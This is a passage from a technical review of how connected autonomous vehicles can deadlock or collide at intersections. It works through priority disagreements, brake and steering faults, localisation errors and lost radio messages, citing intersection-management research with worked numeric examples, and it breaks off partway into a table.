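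One missed signal is enough to cause a deadlock. Suppose traffic drives on the left, as in the paper, and three cars are waiting: one going straight from the north, one going straight from the east, and one turning right from the west. Each car conflicts with the other two, so only one can go at a time, and the northern lane has priority.

If the northern car misses the western car's signal, it assumes that car is going straight. It then calculates that the eastern and western cars can cross together and waits for them. Those two cars have read the signals correctly and are waiting for the northern car. If every car sees the same case in the paper's check of all 255 cases, the check would miss this deadlock.

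The paper does deal with one way cars may have different information, when a new car arrives after the others have decided. It adds a two-metre buffer before the intersection, where cars can still reconsider. A car more than halfway into the buffer has the right of way.

Cars can make their lists agree by broadcasting the values that determine the order. Under first-come, first-served (FCFS), for example, a car whose clock is two seconds behind will report that it arrived two seconds earlier than it did. It may be placed ahead of cars that arrived before it, but every car that receives the report will give it the same place in the order.

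A mistake shared by all the cars is harmless only if it concerns the order in which they cross. If every car records an occupied cell as empty, the cars can still crash even though their records agree.

### What has to be true

| Assumption | Why the proofs need it |
|---|---|
| One common priority order | The lower-ranked car must know that it ranks lower. |
| True positions | A car must be in the cell that it reports. |
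| Accurate stops | A car that has to wait in one cell must not roll into the next. |
| Messages that arrive | Cars must learn who ranks above them and which cells have become free. |
| One time base | FCFS, AMP-IP's forecasts and DICA's timetables all compare times from different vehicles. |
| Cars that go when they can | The proofs show that some car is free to move, but it must also work and have room on the exit road. |

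Not every design needs all six. Lin and colleagues, for example, replace the common ranking with a common schedule.

Azimi and colleagues say that their protocols do not handle position errors, and they studied lost messages by simulation, separately from the proof. Other protocols are designed to allow for late messages. A proof of deadlock freedom does not show how vehicles can recover if an assumption fails and they block each other, and Aoki and Rajkumar point out that earlier work on intersection management did not consider recovery from deadlock.

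### Recent designs that assume less

*Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) describes a method in which cars exchange no messages. Each car uses its own sensors to work out which conflict zones the others need, and gives priority to the car that will reach the intersection soonest. The proof is again that a cycle of waiting cars would contain a highest-priority car, and the rule allows that car to go. The method doesn't need synchronised clocks either, because it uses relative positions and speeds.

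Every car must still work out the same order, which now depends entirely on perception. For cars that have nearly stopped, the formula gives priority to the one closest to its entry line. If two cars stop 50 and 60 centimetres from their lines, a measurement error of little more than 10 centimetres could make one car work out the opposite order and leave both waiting. Random errors would probably change within moments and end the standoff, but a constant error in one car's sensors could prolong it.

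When priorities are exactly equal, each tied car decides at random whether to treat itself as first. With two cars, the chance that exactly one does so is one in two at each step. Soltani and colleagues give a formula in which ties among more cars end sooner, but that seems too optimistic, because with four cars the chance is only one in four. If the tie persists, the cars fall back on arrival order as each has observed it, which again requires their observations to agree.

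In *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026), cars still use V2V, but each car near the intersection commits to GO or YIELD and broadcasts its decision, so the others do not have to infer it. This removes one source of disagreement. However, the cars still compare arrival times from different vehicles, and a car that has yielded negotiates again only after the conflicting car has left.

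One simulation study covers all 81 combinations of left turns, right turns and straight crossings for four cars and reports success in every case, but it does not prove deadlock freedom. The simulated cars follow their paths perfectly. In one test, moving a car's starting point by one metre changed the crossing order and cut the time until the last car left from 17.2 to 12.5 seconds. An order this sensitive to position is fine if every car is told the result, but would be risky if each car had to calculate it separately.

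Other designs set no order in advance. Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic (2025), in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, have cars at a motorway merge repeatedly predict one another's actions and correct their own when the predictions prove wrong. They attribute the absence of gridlock to an instability in which small differences between hesitating cars grow until one goes ahead.

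Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, turn this idea into a theorem for groups of any finite size. Their method needs no messages, common clock or preset priorities. Each vehicle has a decision value z, which is positive when it tends to speed up and negative when it tends to slow down. The value changes according to

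τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(uh).

Here τ sets how quickly z responds, and the term −ρz pulls z back towards zero, where the vehicle keeps its normal speed. The evidence h is positive if the vehicle seems likely to reach the crossing point first and negative if it seems likely to arrive later, and u sets how strongly the vehicle responds to this evidence. A vehicle that is slightly ahead speeds up, which puts it further ahead and strengthens the evidence. As a conflict becomes urgent, this feedback outweighs the pull towards zero, and even a tiny difference settles the order. Vehicles do not need matching lists, because they respond to the same gap between them and each can see the other speed up or slow down.

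The theorem assumes that all the vehicles follow the method, detect one another early enough, and have limited tracking errors and delays. Whichever vehicle is in front must be able to keep moving, which excludes breakdowns. There must also be some small difference between the vehicles for the feedback to amplify, which is always the case in practice.

Sinhmar and colleagues also exclude head-on encounters. In their model, the stretch of path on which two vehicles could come too close extends d / sin α either side of the crossing point, where d is the required separation and α is the angle between the paths. This distance is d at a right angle and almost six times d at 10 degrees. It grows without limit as the angle approaches zero, so the theorem does not cover two cars that meet head-on on a single-track lane.

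## Control failures: vehicles that stop in the wrong place

The proofs of deadlock freedom assume that a car stops where its software planned. A control failure is a fault in braking, steering or speed control that breaks this assumption. Even if the car has correct data about its position and whose turn it is, it may stop on a piece of road that another car needs to use.

### How an overrun becomes a deadlock

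A car approaching its stop line at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) needs 16.7 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it starts braking at that distance but its brakes are 10% weaker than the controller expects, it needs 18.5 metres and would stop almost two metres past the line. Normally the controller detects the shortfall and brakes harder. It can't do so if the car is already braking as hard as it can, perhaps because the road is icy or the car started braking too late.

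A car that stops two metres past the line is harmless if nobody else needs that piece of road. A deadlock requires the car to be in the path of a car with higher priority, as in cases (b) and (c) of Aoki and Rajkumar. Cars that overrun the line tend to have low priority, because a car with priority usually has no reason to stop there.

An intersection manager doesn't necessarily prevent deadlock when a car overruns its stopping point. The car has no reservation for the space it occupies, so the manager's schedule shows that space as free and the manager can assign it to other cars. Those cars arrive, detect the obstacle and stop. Meanwhile, the manager rejects the overrunning car's requests because the other cars hold the reservations.

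A steering fault can do the same thing less visibly. If a turning car swings wide and stops with its front in a neighbouring cell, the list of cells it broadcasts under the protocols of Azimi and colleagues doesn't include that cell, so the other cars treat the cell as free.

### A breakdown that turns into a deadlock

A car that cannot move, like the mini-car with the flat battery, causes a blockage but no deadlock. Some of these stops are deliberate. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes how an automated vehicle with a serious fault, such as a brake or steering failure, should bring itself to a safe condition without a driver's help. The paper's algorithm steers the vehicle to the emergency lane. An intersection has no emergency lane, so a car that fails there may have to stop where it is. Tandon (2026) analyses public reports of such fallback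 stops obstructing traffic and emergency services.

Repairing the stopped car ends an ordinary blockage, but in a deadlock the repaired car would still not move, because it would have to give way to a car that it is blocking.

A temporary stall can turn into a deadlock under AMP-IP, which lets a lower-ranked car use a shared cell first if it expects to be more than two seconds ahead. In an example on the same four-by-four grid, car A drives east through cells 9, 10, 11 and 12. Car B, which ranks lower, turns left from the north through cells 2, 6, 10, 11 and 12. A is 5 seconds from cell 10 and B is 2.5 seconds away, with similar margins at the next two cells, so B may go first.

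B enters cell 10 and loses power for four seconds. The protocol still gives A the right to proceed, so A stops at the end of cell 9 only because of its own sensors. When B's power returns, both vehicles need cell 11. A's forecast is based on its own position, speed and map. If the forecast ignores B, it shows A reaching cell 11 in 1.83 seconds from a standing start. B would have to get there two seconds before that, which is impossible however close B is. B therefore waits for A, while A waits for B to leave cell 10.

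So the faulty car completes the cycle when it recovers. A forecast that included the car standing in front of A would avoid this, because A cannot reach cell 11 until B has moved.

### What a stopped car does to the traffic around it

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated sudden failures in their reservation system. The system's intersection manager schedules cars to miss each other by small margins. Many of these passes would look like imminent collisions to a car's sensors, so the driving software normally ignores other vehicles in the intersection. Extra space around each car allows for small errors, but no reasonable amount can allow for a burst tyre or failed brakes.

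For each run, the researchers picked a random point in the intersection and drew an imaginary line through it in each direction. The first car to cross either line stopped abruptly. Any car that then touched a crashed car also crashed and stayed where it was. The simulation continued for 60 seconds, with three or six lanes in each direction and a total of five or ten cars arriving per second. These arrival rates were close to the highest the intersection manager could handle.

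Without safeguards, more than 70 cars crashed at the six-lane intersection before the collision rate began to fall, and cars were still colliding after a minute. At the three-lane intersection, the number of crashed cars levelled off after about 50 seconds because the smaller space had filled up.

Dresner and Stone then added two safeguards. After a crash, the manager grants no more reservations and broadcasts an emergency signal. Cars that receive the signal stay out of the intersection if they can stop in time, and those already inside start reacting to their sensors again. When every car received the signal, over 60% of incidents involved only the car that the simulator had stopped. When none did, about 3.25 cars crashed on average. Refusing new reservations, which works even if no car receives the signal, therefore brought most of the improvement.

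They decided against making every car brake at once, because cars that would otherwise have cleared the intersection would stop inside it and become obstacles for others. Stopping every car could also leave several working cars in one another's paths, which would make deadlock more likely.

The experiment measures collisions rather than deadlocks. Crashed cars never move again, so every chain of waiting ends at a wreck, and Dresner and Stone left restoring normal traffic to future work. The simulation also notifies the manager of a crash immediately. In a longer version of the paper, they suggest that a device like an airbag trigger could report the crash, but a car that stopped two metres too far forward would not set it off. The manager could also check for a missing Done message, which cars send after crossing, but this message is optional, and a car that overran its line while waiting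 has no reservation to complete.

Au, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, point out that refusing new reservations does not help cars that are already inside the intersection or too close to stop. If these cars all swerve independently, they may hit each other. Au and colleagues therefore have the intersection manager plan for failures before it admits a car. The manager simulates a set of faults, including a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator and a loss of power, at each moment of the proposed crossing. For each simulated fault, it looks for a plan specifying whether every other car should brake and which way it should steer, and it reserves the road those moves would need. If it cannot find a plan, it refuses the request.

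They tested such plans on a miniature intersection. The plans are meant to prevent further collisions, but they could leave cars stopped at odd angles, away from their original paths. They could also delay cars before anything fails. A refused car has to keep repeating its request until the manager has a plan for every fault on its list, which could take a long time in heavy traffic.

### Correcting small errors and making room for large ones

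A car can also drift out of place even if nothing breaks. Some managers assign each car a constant speed. If a headwind slows a car from 10 to 9 metres per second for two seconds, it falls two metres behind, and returning to its assigned speed does not recover the lost distance. A car will also arrive early or late if the manager's model of how quickly it accelerates is wrong.

Khayatian (2021), in *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, measured position error with one-tenth-scale cars. With errors of up to 10% in the controller settings and a 10% disturbance to the motor signal, a car was 54 centimetres from its expected position when it entered the intersection, almost the length of the car. At full scale the error would be 5.4 metres, slightly more than one cell in the grid of Azimi and colleagues, where an overrun of one cell can complete a ring of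 vehicles that block each other.

Khayatian's alternative, Robust Intersection Management (RIM), assigns each car a time and speed of arrival. The car then plans an acceleration that changes at a steady rate,

a(t) = A₀t + B₀,

and chooses the constants A₀ and B₀ so that it arrives at the right time and speed. For example, suppose a car is 15 metres away and travelling at 3 metres per second, and must arrive in 4 seconds at 2.5 metres per second. It begins by accelerating at about 1.4 metres per second squared and ends by braking at about 1.6. All the way in, it compares its position with the plan and corrects the difference, so a gust of wind has no lasting effect.

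Khayatian ran each test 50 times, and RIM's average position error was 18 times smaller than a constant-speed method's. The other remedy is to leave more space around each car. Khayatian considers this impractical because it would take more than three car lengths of extra space. But in the simulations, avoiding the extra space increased throughput by at most 8%, so leaving it may be more practical than the dissertation suggests.

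RIM cannot correct for a car that stops altogether. A further design, R²IM, is meant to handle what Khayatian calls a rogue vehicle, any car that strays from its expected position by more than a set amount, whether through a fault or on purpose. The manager tracks the cars with cameras and broadcasts an emergency when one strays. Every other car then brakes if it can still stop before the intersection, and otherwise drives on. A five-metre car travelling at 20.1 metres per second (45 mph) and braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time only if its centre is at least about 31 metres from the intersection, plus an allowance for delay.

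The manager spaces the cars so that each can still stop before entering when the car ahead leaves the intersection. In effect, only one car crosses at a time. If it stops halfway, no other car is inside to block its way out, so cars cannot deadlock over road space there. Au and colleagues had seen no obvious way to prevent collisions after every kind of failure except admitting one vehicle at a time.

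In a 20-hour simulation of R²IM, Khayatian injected 500 faults at random. Of these, 110 could have caused a collision, but none did. The proof of safety covers one rogue vehicle at a time. This safety reduces capacity, and R²IM did better than a traffic light only up to about 0.05 cars per lane per second, or 180 per lane per hour.

Khayatian also tested whether traffic recovers after a car stops in the intersection. Average travel times rose and then came back down, but the simulator removed the stopped car after ten seconds. On a real road, the other cars would have to wait for a tow truck to remove it.

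### A safe distance from the conflict zone

In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*, Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues adapt RSS, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, to let several cars use an intersection together. Each car must keep a safe distance from its conflict zones. Under RSS, a car that keeps the required distances cannot be to blame for a collision.

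For each conflict zone, one car has precedence, normally the one due to arrive first. The other must always be able to stop before the zone, even if the leading car brakes without warning. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b.

Here v is the yielding car's speed, ρ is the delay before it responds, a is its maximum acceleration and b is its braking rate. The term vρ is the distance the car covers during the delay if its speed stays constant. In the worst case it accelerates throughout the delay, which adds ½aρ² to that distance and raises its speed to v + aρ. The last term is the braking distance from that higher speed.

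In the simulations, the delay ρ was 0.2 seconds, a was 5 metres per second squared and b was 8. The delay is twice the 0.1-second interval between broadcasts because the leading car may start braking just after it has sent a message. At 10 metres per second, the three terms are 2, 0.1 and 7.6 metres, so the car needs about 9.7 metres.

The full safe distance is

D = d − e + (L₁ + L₂) / 2,

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the cars. Khayatian and colleagues measure from the centre of each car, so half of each length has to be added, which makes 5 metres for two five-metre cars. The term e is the distance that the leading car would travel along the shared path while braking. Where two paths cross, e is zero, because a car that stops in the zone leaves no room for the other. The yielding car in the example must therefore stay 14.7 metres away. If it were following the other car in the same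 lane at the same speed, e would be 6.25 metres and the safe distance only 8.4 metres.

The requirement ends when the leading car is so close to the far end of the zone that it would exit even under full braking. This distance is also measured from the car's centre, so the zone must be large enough to include the rear half of the car.

To test the rule, Khayatian and colleagues simulated two cars meeting at an intersection and two at a merge. They made the leading car brake suddenly to a stop and repeated the run, shifting the start of braking by 0.1 seconds each time over a 30-second period. At 10 metres per second, each shift is one metre, small enough to cover stops before, inside and after the conflict zone. At the intersection, the other car stopped when the leading car stopped inside the zone and continued when the leading car stopped before or after it.

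There were no collisions, and Khayatian and colleagues report that the cars always stayed at least 5 metres apart. If they measured this between the cars' centres, like the other distances, two five-metre cars in line would be touching at 5 metres.

The test covers a fault in the leading car, but the rule also relies on the yielding car's own brakes. If these provide only 6 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 12.2 metres to stop, which puts its front bumper at the edge of the conflict zone. With weaker brakes, it would stop inside the zone. A car with a known brake fault could keep a longer distance. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) mentions a related method in which faulty and normal vehicles use different decision models. Both approaches depend on detecting the fault before the car needs its brakes.

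### Safe but unable to move

The safe-distance rule holds back the yielding car but does not ensure that the leading car moves. Khayatian and colleagues give a car that has stopped inside a conflict zone an arrival time of zero, so it keeps precedence there until it leaves. This is sensible because no other car can use the zone in the meantime. But the stopped car may have to yield at the next zone on its path. If the car with precedence at that next zone is waiting for the stopped car to move, neither can go, even though both are keeping a safe distance.

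This kind of cycle can form without a fault. In another simulation, four cars approached an intersection at the same speed and from the same distance, all intending to turn left. Each had to yield to one neighbour while another yielded to it. They slowed down together, so none gained an advantage, and they eventually stopped. They would have waited forever without the separate procedure that Khayatian and colleagues use to find and break cycles.

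The rule can also trap a car that has stopped too close to the conflict zone. Even for a stationary car, the formula requires about 5.2 metres between its centre and the conflict zone, or 2.7 metres from its front bumper. A car closer than this may not move forward until the leading car has cleared the zone. If it is also standing in the leading car's path, it would have to back up, which the simulated cars could not do because their minimum speed was zero.

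## Localisation errors: vehicles that misjudge where they are

A car with perfect brakes can still stop in the wrong place if it misjudges its own position, because it stops where it calculates the stop line to be. This blocks the road, as a control failure does, but the error does not appear in the car's own data.

*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute from relative positioning. Satellite receivers give an absolute position, a point on the globe. Cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and wheel sensors measure where the car is relative to its surroundings or its previous position. These measurements are precise but drift over time, so the car needs absolute positions to correct them. It often also needs a map to find its distance from a stop line. A map that shows the line two metres too far forward has the same effect as a two-metre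 position error.

### Inside the intersection, but outside by its own estimate

In Aoki and Rajkumar's protocol, a vehicle standing at its stop line is in a state called WAIT. They point out that such a vehicle is certain to be outside the intersection only if its localisation works. If its localisation fails, the vehicle may be standing on the same piece of road it is waiting for others to cross.

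The error also affects the messages the car sends to others. Under the protocols of Azimi and colleagues, each car chooses its message by using its GPS position, speed and map to work out whether it is approaching the intersection, inside it or past it. A car that is two metres over the line but calculates that it is outside keeps sending ENTER, the message for a car that is still approaching.

A position error matters less for deadlock while the car is moving. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second estimates its position five metres behind its true one, it switches from ENTER to CROSS half a second late. But a car that has stopped to give way may keep sending the wrong message for as long as it waits.

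### A worked example with five-metre cells

In the MP-IP example, car D drives east and has to wait in cell 9 while car A, which ranks higher, drives south through cell 10. Suppose D is 4.5 metres long and plans to stop in the middle of its five-metre cell. Its front bumper should stop 4.75 metres from the western edge of the intersection, and cell 10 begins 5 metres from that edge. A is 1.8 metres wide and drives down the middle of cell 10, so its near side is 6.6 metres from the same edge.

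If D's estimate lags behind its true position, D stops too far forward by the same amount:

| Error | D's front bumper | Cell D reports | Cells D occupies | Can A get past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 m | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 1 m | 5.75 m | 9 | 9 and 10 | Yes, with 0.85 m to spare |
| 2 m | 6.75 m | 9 | 9 and 10 | No |
| 5 m | 9.75 m | 9 | 10 | No |

D's report becomes false once the error exceeds 0.25 metres, and D blocks A once the error exceeds 1.85 metres. A then stops because its sensors detect D, while D waits for A to pass through cell 10. An error of less than half a cell can therefore cause a deadlock. An error in the other direction makes D stop short, which leaves A's path clear.

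If D's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, D has about a 3% chance of stopping in A's path. With a standard deviation of five metres, the chance is about 36%. These figures assume that D relies only on its position estimate and does not detect A in time to stop earlier.

### Stop lines that exist only in software

A camera can check the position of a painted stop line but not a virtual one, because a virtual line isn't marked on the road. Autoware's *behavior velocity intersection module*, part of an open-source driving system, uses the stop line on the map if there is one. Otherwise, it finds the first point on the car's path where the car's outline would overlap the area it has to watch for other traffic, and places a virtual stop line a set distance before that point.

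Even if the arithmetic is right, the calculated line can be in the wrong place because the map misplaces a lane or the value for the car's length is incorrect. The calculation is also based on the waiting car's own outline, so it would not by itself leave extra room for a lorry that swings outside its lane. This is why the waiting car has to recalculate the line in case (d) of Aoki and Rajkumar.

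Mapmakers must also place stop lines accurately. Autoware's *category stop line*, a set of mapping rules, requires them to draw the line along the edge of the paint that a vehicle reaches first. If a mapmaker uses the far edge instead, every car using that map will stop too far forward by the width of the paint.

A car can also overrun the line after stopping correctly. Autoware's *behavior velocity stop line module* gives the example of a car that needs 0.5 metres to stop once it starts moving. If it is 0.3 metres short of its stopping point and tries to close the gap, it will overshoot by 0.2 metres. The module therefore has a setting that keeps a car where it is if it has already stopped close enough. This should also help when a stationary car's position estimate drifts backwards, making the car appear short of the line.

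### Waiting for space that is empty

Now suppose D has stopped correctly in cell 9, but its position estimate drifts forward by a metre. D reports that it is partly in cell 10, which is empty. Under MP-IP, A would drive on, because it outranks D and its sensors show a clear road. But an intersection manager that treats every reported position as occupied would hold A back. A would then wait for D to leave cell 10, while D waits for A to cross.

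Sideways errors can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. If a car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, an error of more than 1.75 metres puts its estimated centre in the next lane. This can defeat Lu's rule that the manager considers only the first car in each lane. Suppose traffic drives on the right and both approach lanes allow right turns. Car 1 is at the front of the right-hand lane and wants to turn right, but its estimate puts it in the left-hand lane. Car 2 is behind Car 1 and wants to go straight on.

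If the manager relies on the reported positions, it treats car 2 as first in the right-hand lane and confirms car 2's plan. Car 1's turn, calculated from the left-hand lane, would cut across car 2's path, so the manager schedules it for later. Car 1 then has to wait for car 2, which is stuck behind it. Car 2's forward sensors could prevent this by detecting the car in front.

*Location as a service with a MEC architecture* (2026) describes a system that combines the satellite positions of nearby road users and calculates how likely each is to be in each lane. An intersection manager could use these probabilities to reserve every path a car might plausibly take, though that would leave less room for others.

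### When cars disagree about who is closer

Position errors can also make vehicles disagree about which will arrive first. Suppose A is 20 metres from the intersection and B is 22 metres away, travelling at the same speed. B's satellite receiver places it five metres too far forward, so B broadcasts a distance of 17 metres. A compares this with its own 20 metres and calculates that B will arrive first. B compares the two distances using its cameras and lidar and correctly calculates that A will arrive first, so each yields to the other.

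If the error were instead in A's broadcast and put A 25 metres away, both cars could conclude that they were first, because B would compare the 25 metres with its own 22 while A would rely on its own sensors. The cars could avoid both outcomes by using only the broadcast distances to decide their order. In the first case, B would then have to use the 17 metres it broadcast, even though its sensors provide a better estimate.

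However, a car can still be blocked even when all the cars agree on the order. In the five-metre-cell example, they can all use D's false position and agree that A goes first, but D is still in A's way.

The same applies if all the cars share a satellite error. Suppose every estimate is two metres too far west. An eastbound car then stops two metres past its line, while a westbound car stops two metres short. Northbound and southbound cars are two metres off to the side, enough to put them in the wrong lane. The cars may still agree on an order, but the eastbound car could block the car that should go first.

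### How accurate positioning is

Saleh and colleagues cite a localisation accuracy requirement of 0.15 metres for cooperative manoeuvres, including automated intersection crossing. This is a three-sigma figure, so about 99.7% of errors should be smaller if they are normally distributed. An error of 0.15 metres would fit within the 0.25 metres that D has to spare at each end of its cell.

Ordinary satellite positioning is much less accurate. *Location as a service with a MEC architecture* reports that typical errors often exceed five metres, which is a whole cell in the example. The causes include errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits, delays in the atmosphere, and signals that bounce off buildings before they reach the receiver.

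In *UrbanV2X*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured positioning errors in a part of Hong Kong equipped for testing connected vehicles, using a commercial receiver and corrections from a public base station. In one test, they left the car beside a roundabout for 30 minutes, then recalculated its position using a nearby roadside receiver as the reference. The root-mean-square error in the table gives large errors more weight than the average does.

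| Test | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in dense city streets | 11.0 m | 18.6 m |
| Driving on city streets and a highway | 6.8 m | 12.4 m |
| Parked beside a roundabout | 14.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Parked, with the roadside reference | 8.2 m | 8.4 m |

The results for the parked car matter most for deadlock. The two measures are close together, which means the size of the error stayed fairly steady, with a standard deviation of about five metres around an average of 14 metres. A waiting car's error therefore may not disappear if the car waits a little longer. The roadside receiver reduced the error by almost half, but the remaining error was still longer than most cars.

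These figures overstate the problem for a well-equipped automated car because they do not separate height errors from horizontal ones and cover satellite positioning without help from cameras or lidar. The test car's reference system, which combined corrected satellite signals with a precise gyroscope, had a rated error of five centimetres. Saleh and colleagues report that newer correction services have reduced errors to decimetres in automotive use. It is less clear how often such systems fail between tall buildings.

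A car can detect when its position estimate has become unreliable. Saleh and colleagues describe a method from aviation in which the positioning system calculates a safe bound on its error, called the protection level, and compares it with the largest error the task allows, called the alert limit. For a mid-size car on a freeway, they cite an alert limit of 0.72 metres to either side. At an intersection, a car whose protection level exceeded the alert limit could warn the others that it might be over the line. It could also check its position or back up, which it would have no reason to do if it treated its estimate as reliable.

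### What researchers have measured

The Carnegie Mellon group behind MP-IP took up the problem early. In *WiP abstract*, a one-page report on work in progress, Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues (2013) set out to study how the inaccuracy of common GPS devices affects their protocols and what changes would keep them safe and efficient. In *STIP*, Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) proposed such changes and reported simulations with no collisions and up to 87.82% more throughput than traffic lights. Because this figure is a best-case comparison with traffic lights, it does not show how much the changes reduce the protocols' throughput.

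*Impact of Positioning Uncertainty on Autonomous Intersection Management System* (Chamideh, Tärneberg and Kihl, 2024) simulates three neighbouring intersections. A manager at each intersection sets the cars' speeds using inaccurate positions, while each car uses its own sensors to keep clear of the car ahead. The paper compares satellite positioning alone, where 40% of errors exceed 10 metres, with two systems that also use 5G base stations. Errors reach 10 metres with one base station and are at most a few metres with two.

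With satellite positioning alone and 500 vehicles per hour in each lane, cars collided about 16 times per hour, compared with about 175 times when nothing controlled them. With one base station, the system was safe below 500 vehicles per hour, and with two it was safe at every traffic level tested. Larger position errors also slowed traffic, because cars had to brake for conflicts that the manager had not predicted.

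Chamideh and colleagues measured speed, acceleration and collisions, but not deadlock. A low average speed would not by itself indicate deadlock, because ordinary braking also lowers it. Their model also leaves out wrong-lane errors, because every car follows its path perfectly and the manager's estimate of the car's position can be off only along that path.

No published study has measured how often a localisation error leads to deadlock. Aoki and Rajkumar's simulator includes a localisation model, but they varied the amount of traffic and the length of the shared road, not the position error. Khayatian's tests of R²IM with model cars used a motion-capture system to track the cars, so they did not include satellite positioning errors.

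### What wider safety margins cost

The usual protection against position errors is a safety buffer, extra space that the manager reserves around each car. Suppose five-metre cars take turns to cross a five-metre conflict zone at 10 metres per second. Each car occupies the zone for one second, from when its front enters until its rear leaves. A buffer at both ends of the car makes this longer:

| Buffer at each end | Time per car | Most cars per hour |
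|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 s | 3,600 |
| 0.15 m | 1.03 s | about 3,500 |
| 1 m | 1.20 s | 3,000 |
| 5 m | 2.00 s | 1,800 |
| 15 m | 4.00 s | 900 |

A buffer for the accuracy that Saleh and colleagues cite reduces capacity by about 3%, while one for a five-metre error reduces it by half. These losses apply to a zone in constant use. In lighter traffic, much of the extra time would have gone unused, which may be why leaving out a large buffer gained so little in Khayatian's simulations. That buffer was meant for control errors and disturbances, but a buffer for position errors takes up road space in the same way.

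Buffers can also cause deadlock if the stop lines stay where they are. A car with a five-metre buffer, waiting one metre before a conflict zone, appears to cover four metres of the zone. A manager that counts the buffer as occupied space will refuse the car with priority, even though the road is clear. The stop line therefore has to move back at least as far as the buffer extends.

Under MP-IP, cars also wait inside the intersection, where there is little room to move back. A 4.5-metre car with a one-metre buffer at each end no longer fits in a five-metre cell, so a car waiting in cell 9 would also claim part of cell 10. Larger cells would leave fewer places to wait. If the cars had to wait at the edge of the intersection instead, MP-IP would lose its advantage over the group's earlier protocols.

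## Lost and late messages

Even a car with an accurate position fix depends on radio for information about other cars' planned movements. Buildings, lorries and competing transmissions can block or delay a message. A car that receives nothing usually cannot determine whether a message was lost or never sent, so its designers have to choose whether it should go, which risks a collision, or wait, which risks a deadlock.

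### The choice of default

The protocols of Azimi and colleagues use both defaults at different moments. A car drives on unless it has received a message from a higher-ranked car whose path conflicts with its own. In one simulated example, car A arrives from the north to turn left, and car B arrives slightly later to go straight on. B lets A go first when reception is perfect, but when losses are heavy, B receives none of A's messages, doesn't slow down and hits it.

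Once B has learned about A, it waits if it receives no further messages. If B misses every message showing that their shared cell is free, it keeps waiting after A has gone, unless its sensors can confirm that the cell is empty.

Sensors can also turn a near-collision into a deadlock. If B enters before receiving any of A's messages and its sensors detect A just in time to brake, B may stop in A's path. A then cannot move until B does, but once B starts receiving A's messages, its rules require it to give way to A.

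In *AROW*, Shah, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe a protocol for intersections with stop signs that also lets a car cross if it receives no messages. The car announces itself ten metres before the sign and waits two seconds for messages from others. If none arrive, it treats the intersection as empty and crosses. This is reasonable if, as they assume, every vehicle has a radio and no message is lost.

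Zheng and colleagues chose the opposite default, in which a vehicle may not enter without a Confirm from the intersection manager. A lost Confirm cannot cause a collision, but it leaves the vehicle waiting.

### How often every message fails

Azimi and colleagues tested their protocols with an imperfect radio channel. They simulated a four-way intersection of four-lane roads, with 1,000 cars per run and between 0.1 and 1 car per second arriving from each direction. They set the radio range to 200 metres and determined which messages arrived using the Nakagami-m model, which describes how a signal's strength varies when it reaches the receiver by several paths. They ran the model with m set to 1, 2 and 3, where 1 represents an intersection with tall buildings blocking the view and higher values represent fewer obstacles.

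They recorded no accidents at any traffic level. Their explanation is that a car needs only one message from another approaching car to detect the conflict and stop in time. The chance of receiving at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P)^N,

where P is the chance that a single message arrives and N is the number sent in the time available. Cars in the simulation started broadcasting 20 metres before the intersection, ten times a second. Azimi and colleagues calculated that this left at least half a second to react, enough for five messages. If half of all messages arrive, the chance of receiving at least one of five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. They report average values very close to 100% for cars up to 100 metres apart. To reach 99.9% with five messages, each would need about a 75% chance of arriving.

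The half-second depends on speed and braking. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 of the 20 metres to stop. That leaves time for only about three messages, and at 50% reception the chance of receiving at least one falls to 87.5%.

The formula also assumes that each loss is independent of the one before. A lorry parked between two cars could block all five messages. Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, allow for such bursts with a second probability, ξ, the chance that a message fails if the previous one did. The chance of losing five in a row is then (1 − P)ξ⁴:

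| Chance that one message arrives | All five lost, independent losses | All five lost, ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 6.6% |

With bursts this long, even a channel that delivers 90% of messages would leave about one car in 15 uninformed. Savic and colleagues note that road measurements generally support treating message losses as independent, but that a long obstruction could make them dependent. Azimi and colleagues do not report testing bursts, so their accident-free runs provide little evidence about what happens when the line of sight stays blocked for several messages.

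The experiment counted accidents but not deadlocks. Each run ended when the last car reached its destination, so a permanent deadlock would have kept the run from ending, and a temporary one would have shown up only as delay.

Raising transmission power increases the range, but then more cars share the channel and their messages interfere with one another. Message loss is therefore likely to be worst in heavy traffic, when cars have the most conflicts to settle.

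### A permission that always comes too late

Late messages can hold up a car even if none are lost, as in Zheng and colleagues' example of a single vehicle stuck at an empty intersection. It comes from an early version of their protocol, in which a vehicle may use only a Confirm that answers its latest Request. The manager checks its inbox once per time unit, and the vehicle repeats its Request after a timeout of the same length. The vehicle's original Request, number 0, is already in the inbox when the manager finishes with other traffic at time 1:

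| Time | Vehicle | Manager |
|---|---|---|
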